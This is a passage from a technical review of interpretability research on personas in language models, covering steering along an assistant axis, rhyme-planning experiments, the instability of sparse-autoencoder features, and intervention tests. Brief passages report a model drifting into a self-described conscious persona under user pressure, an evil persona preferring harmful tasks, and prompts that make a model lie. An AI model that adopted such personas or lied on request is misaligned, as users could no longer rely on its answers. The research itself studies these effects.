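Holding the continuation fixed removes some effects by design, such as any that the pirate's prompt has by making the model write "Arr". Since style is arguably part of a persona, a small speaker effect does not mean that two personas behave alike. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona gave the answers more expert depth but lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Both are properties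 of the text a model writes, so a study that fixes the text can detect only whatever trace of them is in the activations.

### The persona during the user's turn

The user's messages are a natural choice for the fixed text, because they can stay the same whichever persona replies. Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the persona stays active while the model processes these messages. They ran Qwen 3 32B on a conversation designed by Lu and colleagues, in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call the resulting persona Aura. At each turn, they measured the model's position on the assistant axis, which separates the default Assistant from other characters.

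In one condition, the model drifted towards Aura. In the other, the researchers steered it back towards the Assistant whenever its position on the axis fell below a threshold, but only at the tokens of its replies. The two conditions diverged during the replies, as intended, but the positions at the user's tokens were nearly identical throughout. The researchers suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turn, and its own persona only while it replies.

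The experiment is fair evidence for a narrower claim, that in this conversation the persona in the replies had little effect along one direction at the user's tokens. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary. They changed the persona by steering, so a persona prompt might have a different effect. The persona could also affect the user's tokens along other directions. The user's wording, which is the same in both conditions, also influences the position on the axis and could hide a small persona effect. Measuring the noise floor, or testing a change known to affect the user's tokens, would show how small an effect the comparison could detect.

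The persona must somehow persist across the user's turn. When Beckmann and Butlin edited what attention had stored at the model's earlier replies, the model called itself a language model instead of a "ghost in the machine".

If this result generalises, the position of the fixed text in the conversation matters a lot. A comparison at the user's words, such as the "you" tokens that Danilov and colleagues recorded, could find the same features under every persona even though the replies depend on different features. Putting the fixed text in the assistant's turn is safer, because the model is supposed to be speaking as the character there. Similar features at the user's words would still be informative about the network, because they may belong to processing that does not depend on the character.

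### Plans for rhymes

Rhyming couplets are a popular test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (recounted in *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The suppression changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

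Jacopin describes two further tests from the Anthropic study. In one, the researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In the other, they added the feature for a chosen word in 25 randomly selected poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

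The results in open models are mixed. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from one rhyme sound to another at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Most models then used the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. But steering at the last word may only change the sound that the model retrieves when the rhyme is due, which would not require a plan. A second test is better evidence of planning. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply a new final word. The new word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the rest of the line had already been leading towards that sound.

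Hanna and Ameisen found less preparation of this kind in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the ending, and the larger models produced the new sound about 40% of the time. However, the words the models wrote before the ending made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan requires both a cause of the later word and a context that prepares for it, so this result meets at most one of the two requirements.

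*Where's the Plan?* tested which position controls the rhyme by patching in activations from a poem with a different rhyme sound. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme up to about layer 30. In later layers, patching the line break worked instead, producing the other poem's sound in up to 63% of samples. Patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the last word controlled the rhyme throughout. In these two models, attention may have copied the sound to the line break without the copy affecting the rhyme, which would explain why the rhyme could still be decoded there.

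Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found none. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. Steering at the line break with the feature for a word had a strong effect, but not the one expected of a plan. In one setup, the word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change to the new sound. A feature that promotes a word can therefore be active at the line break without being a plan to end on that word. Jacopin does not treat these results as refuting the plan, since larger models may behave differently.

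### A persona-swap test

These studies changed the rhyme and kept the persona fixed. To find out whether a plan belongs to the persona or to the network, one can keep the first line and change the persona. The model should be one that relies on a plan at the line break, such as Gemma-3-27B. In a model that looks back at the rhyme word instead, the line break would look the same under every persona because it holds no plan.

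Suppose the persona prompts are "You are a pirate" and "You are a banker". After each one come the same request for a couplet and the same first line in the assistant's turn, "The harbour clerk looked up at me". At the line break, everything after the persona prompt is still identical, so there is no text effect. The researcher records the features there for candidate rhymes such as "sea", "fee" and "key", and for the sound they share. The model then writes the second line freely, many times under each prompt, to show how often each ending occurs with each persona.

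Suppose the "sea" feature is stronger under the pirate prompt, and the pirate's lines often end in "sea". The model could be planning to end the line with "sea", or the word "pirate" could be activating the feature regardless of the rhyme. Testing a line that ends in a different sound, such as "The harbour clerk put down his pen", distinguishes these explanations. The table gives invented values of the "sea" feature for each case.

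| Persona | Plan: line ends in "me" | Plan: line ends in "pen" | Association: line ends in "me" | Association: line ends in "pen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Banker | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After "me", the personas differ by 4 whether the feature belongs to a plan or is only an association with pirates. After "pen", which doesn't rhyme with "sea", the difference falls to 0 if the feature belongs to a plan but stays at 4 if it is only an association. The evidence for a persona-dependent plan is therefore an interaction between persona and rhyme sound, which is 4 if the feature belongs to a plan and 0 if it is only an association.

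Other patterns would point elsewhere:

| Result at the line break | What it favours | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The word features differ and match each persona's later endings, while the sound features are the same | The character affects the choice of word, and the network's rhyming mechanism is shared | An association with the persona prompt |
| The word features are the same, and so are the endings | The predictor, but only weakly | Both characters would have chosen that word |
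| The word features are the same, but the endings differ | The predictor, which prepares candidates whoever is speaking | The features have no influence on the ending |
| The word features differ, but the endings are the same | A confound | Vocabulary or wording in the persona prompts |
| No rhyme features are active under either persona | Neither | The model finds the rhyme later, or the dictionary lacks the features |

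The sound features need their own control, because attention may have copied the sound of "me" to the line break without any plan to rhyme. One control is to put the same line in a prose passage, where no rhyme is expected. If the features are just as active there, they are not evidence of a plan.

A persona who cannot rhyme would be a sharper test. "You are a clerk who cannot rhyme" could be compared with "You are a clerk who cannot swim", which differs by one word and also describes a limitation. If the rhyme features were equally strong under both prompts, but the clerk who cannot rhyme ended the line on a word that doesn't rhyme, the network would have prepared rhymes that the character does not use. This result would most favour the predictor. But a model may need to represent the rhymes to avoid them, and the word "rhyme" in the prompt could activate some of the features by itself.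 A clerk who has never read a poem would be a useful third persona, since that prompt implies a lack of skill without mentioning rhyme.

If the rhyme features disappear along with the rhymes, the plan may depend on the character, or the prompt may have changed the kind of text the model predicts. In Jacopin's experiments, base models never rhymed when given bare prompts, but rhymed 78% of the time after prompts that prepared them for rhyming verse. Formatting may also have some influence, since *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that putting the rhyme words in HTML bold tags raised the rhyme rate from 78% to 81%.

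The clerk might also fail to rhyme because persona prompts make models follow instructions less strictly, as Ji and colleagues found. The prompt about a clerk who cannot swim helps control for this, because it should weaken instruction-following about as much. If the clerk who cannot rhyme produces good rhymes anyway, the prompt has not changed the model's rhyming, so equal features would be little evidence of whose plan they belong to.

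The features at the line break concern only the choice of the last word. To test whether a persona also changes how the line leads up to that word, researchers could adapt Maar and colleagues' second test. They would remove the persona prompt, the first line and the final word of the second line, and let the model complete what is left. If the pirate's lines lead up to "sea", the model should complete them with "sea" more often than it does pirate lines written for other rhymes. The comparison uses other pirate lines because almost any line about ships makes "sea" a likely ending.

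## Instability of feature dictionaries across contexts and training runs

Giving a model the same text under two personas controls for differences in the text, but the dictionary that turns activations into features adds variation of its own. A small shift in an activation can take a feature below its threshold, so that it no longer counts as active, although the model may represent almost the same thing as before. Dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds also contain partly different features. Either effect can make two personas look more different, or a set of "pirate features" look more definite, than the activations justify.

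### What an adjective does to a noun

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If each feature stood for one property, the features active on "shovel" would stay active after "yellow", and a few for "yellow" would join them. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 series of phrases. They put a noun into the sentence "This is a ___", added one to five adjectives that suited it, and recorded the features active on the noun each time. If *F*₀ is the set active on the bare noun and *F_k* the set with *k* adjectives, the lost-feature rate is

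$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

The numerator counts the features in *F*₀ that are missing from *F_k*. If 40 features are active on the bare noun and 24 of them remain after "yellow", the rate is 16/40, or 40%.

The lost-feature rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and in deep layers a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's features. When both feature sets have the same size, a lost-feature rate of *R* gives a Jaccard overlap of (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*), so a loss of 20% means an overlap of 0.67 and a loss of 60% means 0.25. The overlap of 0.25 is close to the average of 0.21 between personas in *Persona Subgraphs*, although that study compared features from whole attribution graphs instead of a single word.

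Bolik and colleagues looked at the encoder's scores before thresholding to find out how the features disappear. They first applied the same dictionary to earlier layers, where roughly 60% of the features lost in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M had been active. About 80% of these, or roughly half of all the features lost in the middle layers, had a weak score on the noun, between −θ and θ, where θ is the feature's threshold.

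A weak score can be far below the threshold. If the threshold is 5, scores of 4.9 and −4.9 both count as weak, so the result mainly shows that few of these features had strongly negative scores. In Mistral-7B, almost all the lost features that had been active earlier had negative scores. But its dictionary has no learned thresholds, so Bolik and colleagues set the band for weak scores by hand at 0.1 on either side of zero. A band that narrow would produce some of the difference between the models.

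Part of the loss may also reflect a real change in the model. For example, a feature for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off in "a yellow shovel". The adjective also moves the noun one position further from the start of a very short text, and the dictionary's error changes fastest near the start. Both explanations fit the finding that the first adjective usually removed more features than any later one.

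Bolik and colleagues tested two other explanations, interference and feature absorption. In interference, newly added directions partly cancel old ones. Adding random combinations of feature directions to the activations switched off many features, but the losses did not grow with depth as they do for real adjectives. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one, as when a feature for algebra is active and the one for mathematics is not. Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption lost features at similar rates. Absorption could still matter for personas, since a feature for sailors might be inactive wherever one for pirates is active.

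### Near ties in TopK dictionaries

For each activation, a TopK dictionary computes a score for every feature, keeps the *k* highest and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among those it kept. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, rather than on a fixed threshold. Suppose *k* is 3 and the four highest scores are 9 for "ship", 7 for "sea", 2.1 for "tavern" and 2.0 for "trade". If a paraphrase swaps the last two scores, "trade" replaces "tavern". No score has changed by more than 0.1, but the two active sets share only 2 of the 4 features that appear in either, an overlap of 0.5.

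Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features survive paraphrase. They trained dictionaries of three sizes with three values of *k* on one layer of GPT-2 small, using three random starts for each combination. GPT-4o paraphrased the test texts. These are the results for rare features, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, averaged over the three sizes:

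| Features allowed to be active (*k*) | Share of rare features that survived a paraphrase | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near tie, the last feature kept and the first one rejected had scores less than 0.01 apart. Dictionary size hardly affected survival rates, which were 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the smallest dictionary to the largest.

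Allowing more features to be active makes rare ones less reliable because the extra slots go to features with lower scores, which lie close together and are easily reordered by small shifts. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who picks the dictionary with the lowest error may therefore get the one whose set of active features changes most.

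A feature's margin, its score minus the score at the cutoff, predicts whether it will drop out. Huang and colleagues sorted about 38,000 active features into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The margin also predicted dropouts in the six other layers they tested.

The survival rates are less certain. For the dictionary with 12,288 features and *k* = 128, Huang and colleagues report a rate of 0.585 in their main comparison and 0.467 on a larger set of texts. They also averaged the activations over each text before applying a dictionary trained on single tokens, so readings at one token may behave differently. Each dictionary was trained separately, so the rare features at *k* = 128 are not the ones that were rare at *k* = 32.

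Near ties don't fully explain the differences between models either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% of texts had a near tie at *k* = 128, yet rare features survived 93% of the time. In Gemma-2-9B, only about 19% of texts had a near tie at *k* = 64, and the survival rate was 65% to 67%.

In dictionaries with a learned threshold for each feature, such as those in *Gemma Scope*, a rise in one feature's score can't turn another feature off, although a feature near its own threshold can still switch on and off.

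### How reliably a feature responds

The survival rate is a version of feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For paraphrases, Huang and colleagues define it as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

Here *A_i*(*x*) is 1 if feature *i* is active on text *x*, and *x′* is a random paraphrase of *x*. The formula averages over all texts on which the feature is active.

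Low sensitivity creates false differences between personas that share a property. Suppose the property is present in both the pirate's run and the economist's, and its feature activates independently in each with probability *s*. The feature is then active in exactly one run with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 18% when *s* is 0.9 and 50% when *s* is 0.5.

Turner and colleagues measured feature sensitivity in 2024 by searching existing texts for suitable passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to measure it for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. This method avoids describing the feature in words, since a vague description would produce unsuitable passages and make the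 feature look unreliable.

In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human judges, who didn't know which passages had failed to activate the feature, rated 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the originals. The rate was almost the same, 83%, for passages that did activate it, so the failures came mostly from the features and not from poor imitations.

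The results seem to contradict those for GPT-2 on two points. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had less sensitive features, and that allowing more features to be active raised sensitivity slightly. Both sets of results can be correct, because the studies tested different activations. Tian and colleagues took most of their 15 passages from a feature's strongest activations, which lie far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues counted even the weakest activations. Overlap scores also count weak activations, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to them.

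The Gemma averages also leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that activated too rarely in 2 million tokens or stopped activating in shortened passages. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. It would probably have removed any feature that activates only when a persona prompt appears hundreds of tokens earlier.

### Features that stand for different things in different texts

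A feature can also be active under two personas but represent different things in each. Sun and colleagues studied frequently active features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, and some of these seem to follow whatever the text is about. They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one feature in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the same two features was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

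Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions and had another language model judge whether the continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first feature or the second. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features may represent whatever a text's current topic is, or they may have a constant meaning that is hard to put into words, which Sun and colleagues could not rule out.

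If features that are active on more than 10% of tokens follow the topic, the same feature could stand for smuggling in the pirate's answer and consumer prices in the economist's. That feature would raise the overlap between the two answers without being evidence of a shared idea. Researchers can compute the overlap with and without these features to see how much the result depends on them.

Something in the model evidently occupies the directions of these features most of the time, so the features are not just faults in the dictionary. When Sun and colleagues removed those directions from the activations and trained a new dictionary, hardly any of its features were active that often.

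### Context that builds up over a text

*Priors in Time* argues that standard dictionaries are badly suited to anything that lasts over many tokens. Training minimises the sum, over all tokens, of a reconstruction error and a penalty on feature activity, as in Ma and colleagues' theorem. No term in this sum connects one token with another. Statistically, this amounts to assuming that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token, and that the same number of features is active throughout the text.

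Real activations violate both assumptions. Their dimension grows with position, as already described, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation in the two models tested. The study proves that if a dictionary allows no more active features than the number of dimensions in which nearby activations vary, some activations that lie very close together must have different sets of active features. A persona prompt that barely moves the activation could therefore change the features. But the theorem does not establish how often this happens, and ordinary text may contain few such pairs of activations.

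The study also split the activations for stories into slow-changing and fast-changing parts. It then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part matched the pattern in the features, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Standard dictionaries scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. An alternative method first predicts what it can from the preceding context and makes only the remainder sparse. Its predicted component scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part.

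A persona lasts for a whole conversation, so it presumably belongs mostly to the slow part. If so, a standard dictionary would represent a pirate persona's words better than the persona itself. This would add to the bias of sparse dictionaries towards recurring verbal cues. However, the evidence here comes from stories, and the result may not hold for persona prompts.

### Two dictionaries from the same data

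When researchers use one dictionary for both personas, the dictionary's random initialization affects which features the study reports, how many it reports, and whether anyone using another dictionary can find them again. It cannot by itself cause a difference between the personas, because both are measured with the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random initialization. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other so as to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

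Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

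The lists of "signature" features in *Persona Subgraphs* could therefore look quite different with another dictionary. The conclusions might not change, though, because a feature missing from that dictionary may matter little or reappear as a combination of others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other dictionaries. This is well above the figures for Llama and Pythia, though the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

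The unstable features had little effect. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still worsened reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Features for fragments such as "ye'll" may well be unstable, so a list of pirate features could contain many that another dictionary lacks.

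Although the individual features do not reappear, the space they span largely does. Suppose three features in one dictionary point along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In another dictionary, the corresponding features are

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The highest cosine similarity between any of them and any axis is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so no feature has a match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any difference between personas in that space can be written using either set.

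Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data. They placed 20 of 100 known features in a plane, where many sets of directions fit equally well. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well.

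However, the shared space in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.6. The finding shows that the unstable features are not arbitrary, but it only moderately narrows down where they lie.

Instability also depends on the type of dictionary. In the same layer, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK dictionaries, but the dictionaries with a penalty reconstructed the activations less well. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

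### Dictionaries trained on other kinds of text

Researchers often train dictionaries on web pages and then apply them to conversations. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. Suppose that lacking a feature for the direction "speaking as a character" adds 4 to the squared error on every token where that direction is present. If the direction is present in one of every 10,000 tokens of web text and in half the tokens of a role-play collection, the feature would lower the average error by 0.0004 on the web text and by 2 on the role-play collection. A dictionary trained on web pages may therefore never learn that feature.

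If the direction is missing from the dictionary, the pirate and the economist may activate the same features even though the model represents them differently. Or the unfamiliar activation may weakly activate several unrelated features, which could then be mistaken for features of the pirate persona. The dictionary is also likely to fit the pirate less well, because a pirate's banter resembles ordinary web text less than an economist's explanation does.

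There is little direct evidence on how large this problem is for personas. Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that training text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the model. They found that dictionaries trained on text the model itself had written agreed better across random starts. A simple precaution is to measure the reconstruction error separately for each persona. If it is much higher for the pirate, the pirate's features deserve less trust.

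### Which features hold up

Some features are stable. In GPT-2, the most common features, those active on at least half of all activations, survived paraphrase in 96% to almost 100% of cases. Features of intermediate frequency survived 62% to 68% of the time, hardly more often than rare ones. The most common features are of limited use in persona studies because there are few of them. One dictionary of 12,288 features had only 24, compared with 2,599 rare ones. Features active that often are also unlikely to distinguish a pirate persona from an economist persona.

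How strongly a feature activates is probably a better guide to its stability than how often it activates. In Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity was almost unrelated to frequency, with a correlation of −0.06, and in GPT-2, features far above the cutoff almost never dropped out. The features that reappear across dictionaries also carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. The five trait features that Zhang and colleagues tested are consistent with this, since all of them still separated high from low statements after a complete rewrite. A persona feature deserves more confidence if it is strongly active under several wordings of the prompt and has a counterpart in another dictionary.

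### A noise floor for overlap scores

Suppose 40 features are active when the model answers as a pirate and 40 when it answers as an economist, and 16 are active in both. The overlap is 16/64, or 0.25, so the personas appear to have little in common. A researcher then changes "You are a pirate" to "Respond as a pirate" and finds an overlap of 0.35, or about 21 shared features, between the two pirate runs.

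Rewording the pirate prompt therefore replaced about 19 of the 40 features, and changing the persona replaced 24. Only about 5 of those 24 go beyond what a change of wording does. The same overlap of 0.25 would mean much more if rewordings agreed better:

| Overlap between rewordings | Features replaced by rewording | Features replaced by the new persona | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 19 | 24 | 5 |
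| 0.60 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 24 | 20 |

The economist prompt needs rewordings too, and the spread of overlaps matters as well as the average. If overlaps between pairs of pirate prompts range from 0.22 to 0.48, an overlap of 0.25 between the two personas is within the range that wording alone produces.

The rewordings used to measure the noise floor must go through the same steps as the personas. If the model writes its own answers under the pirate and economist prompts, it should also write a new answer for each rewording, because different answers also change the features. If the study uses one fixed continuation, the noise floor should be measured on that continuation. A noise floor measured on fixed text would usually be too low for freely written answers and would make the persona effect look larger than it is.

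Figures from Huang and colleagues suggest that the useful range of overlap can be narrow. In one of their baseline dictionaries, 69% of a text's active features remained active on its paraphrase, compared with about 45% on a paraphrase of a different text. If the sets were equally large, these shares correspond to overlaps of about 0.53 and 0.29. An overlap of 0.4, which looks low on a scale from 0 to 1, would then be about midway between the values for a text's own paraphrase and a paraphrase of an unrelated text.

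### Looking beyond on and off

Because the Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly features are active, it helps to compute a graded version from their values as well:

$$J_w=\frac{\sum_i \min(f_i,g_i)}{\sum_i \max(f_i,g_i)}$$

where *f_i* and *g_i* are feature *i*'s values in the two runs. Suppose the 16 features that the pirate and the economist share each have the value 10 in both runs, while the 24 found only in one run have the value 1. The ordinary overlap is still 0.25, but the graded one is 160/(160 + 24 + 24), or 0.77. The personas share their strong features and differ in faint ones. If the faint features were the shared ones, the graded overlap would be much lower than 0.25.

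Even the graded overlap jumps when a score crosses a learned threshold. Comparing the scores from before the threshold is applied avoids this, and would show which of the features that Bolik and colleagues describe as weak scored just below the threshold. Every feature in the dictionary has such a score, including thousands that are never active, so it makes sense to compare only features that are active in at least one of the runs.

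Repeating the analysis with several dictionaries shows which results depend on a single random start, but the dictionaries need to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries began from the same random seed, so agreement between two of them may overstate how robust a feature is. Another option is to pool features from many runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, but few researchers have dozens of dictionaries to pool.

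A feature with a plausible label still needs this check. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Some features in these dictionaries scored high for interpretability, but hardly any reappeared from one dictionary to the next.

When individual features have no counterpart, researchers can compare the spaces they span. Take *r* directions for the difference between pirate and economist from each dictionary, and write them as the columns of *U* and *V*, with each set at right angles and of length 1. Their overlap is

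$$O=\frac{\|U^\top V\|_F^2}{r}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between all pairs of columns. As in Nadaf's comparison of subject areas, an overlap of 1 means that the two sets span the same space. Random sets have an overlap of *r*/*d* on average, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The three rotated features above have an overlap of 1 with the axes, although none of them has a match. The measure is only informative when *r* is small, because the chance level rises with *r*. In a space of 768 dimensions, it is about 0.005 for 4 directions and 0.78 for 600.

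Raw activations provide a check that does not depend on any dictionary, and using them may lose little. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their active features, and again by the cosine similarity of their raw activations. They compared both groupings with human categories on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer scored 0.30 with features and 0.43 with raw activations. In the larger Gemma 3 models, the scores were closer, and some dictionaries did slightly better than raw activations.

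The two approaches can also be combined to find out how much of a persona difference the dictionary covers. Each activation is the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error *e*, so the difference between the pirate's and the economist's activations is

$$x_P-x_E = W_d(f_P-f_E) + (e_P-e_E)$$

If the whole difference between the two personas has length 10 and the difference in errors has length 8, the dictionary accounts for 1 − 64/100, or 36%, of the whole difference's squared length. The personas could then have practically identical features and still differ a good deal in the part the dictionary leaves out.

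## Testing differences by intervention

A feature can differ reliably between two personas and still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a direction *v* to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Researchers can test a direction that differs between personas by adding it to the model's activations, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength and sign. If the output changes, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the output depends on that direction. The change alone doesn't show what the direction represents. Researchers can also patch in activations from another run, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* did with its one-word personas.

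### Why a pirate voice is not enough

Suppose a feature responds to nautical vocabulary and also promotes it. Steering with this feature makes the model write "Arr" and "ye", so the answer sounds like a pirate. A feature that represents a pirate speaker would produce the same answer, so successful steering does not show whether the feature represents the speaker or the style. Steering also reintroduces the text effect, because any change after the first "Arr" may come from that word rather than directly from the steering.

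Many features that pass a steering test mainly affect style. *The Assistant in Disguise*, an online account of the study by Danilov and colleagues, describes a group of "tone" features that make the model's voice formal, childlike or gritty.

Steering a model along a direction for a behaviour also changes its style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Another model rated the answers on 15 properties, including formality, metaphor and depth of reasoning. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property, 424 changed significantly. Some of these changes could be small, because with up to 1,000 questions per behaviour even a small change can be statistically significant.

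They then added another direction to undo the change in style. They tested this for six properties, using answers in which steering had moved the property from absent to strong or from strong to absent. The added direction returned the property to its original state in about 78% of these answers, and in about 93% the model still preferred the same one of the two options. Style and choice are therefore at least partly separable, although a model can still prefer the same option but much less strongly.

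### Choices with the wording held constant

A better test uses an outcome that does not depend on phrasing. The researcher could ask, "Should our island tax foreign cloth? Answer A for yes or B for no", steer with the supposed pirate direction, and compare the probabilities of A and B before the model has written anything. In half of the runs, A would stand for no. A direction that only promotes dialect should not change the choice. If, across many unrelated questions, the direction shifts the model's choices towards those it makes under the pirate prompt, it promotes more than dialect.

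*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) computed a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B from the model's answers under altruistic and selfish prompts. In a game where the model chose how much of $100 to give away, it gave $15 on average without steering along this direction and up to $55 with it. The word "kind" also appeared 1.1 times per answer with strong steering and almost never without it.

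Sun and Zhang asked for a decision and a short justification together. If the model writes the justification first, writing about kindness may itself lead it to give more. Asking for the amount alone would rule this out. The choice also needs to be measured separately from how the response sounds. In a game about trusting a player who had cheated before, a judge model rated the responses as more forgiving when Sun and Zhang steered more strongly along their forgiveness direction, but the model sent that player less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously, with a small payment of around $30.

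The best evidence of an effect on choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and gave each task a score that explained the choices. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation values, to predict the scores. They then added the direction formed by the probe's weights to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's, without changing the text.

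Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the default Assistant, but steering with it worked under all six personas tested. As they varied the strength and sign of the steering, the chance that the model chose the favoured task rose from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering could make an evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, against its prompt. A direction that only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely would have pushed it towards the harmful task. Gilg and colleagues do not rule out that the direction makes a task more salient rather than more liked.

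They also held the text fixed and changed the persona. The model processed replies that carried out harmful or harmless requests, and the probe scored each one. Harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. This is a 5.67-point interaction between prompt and text. A direction that responds to a mismatch between the two could also produce it, because a harmful reply is unexpected from the Assistant and a harmless one is unexpected from an evil character.

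The readings before the reply give some support to the mismatch explanation. At the end of the user's message, the evil prompt shrank the gap between harmful and harmless requests but did not reverse it. However, prompts that told Gemma to lie did reverse the scores of true and false statements at that point. The steering result is also less exposed to this problem, since the researchers changed the activations directly.

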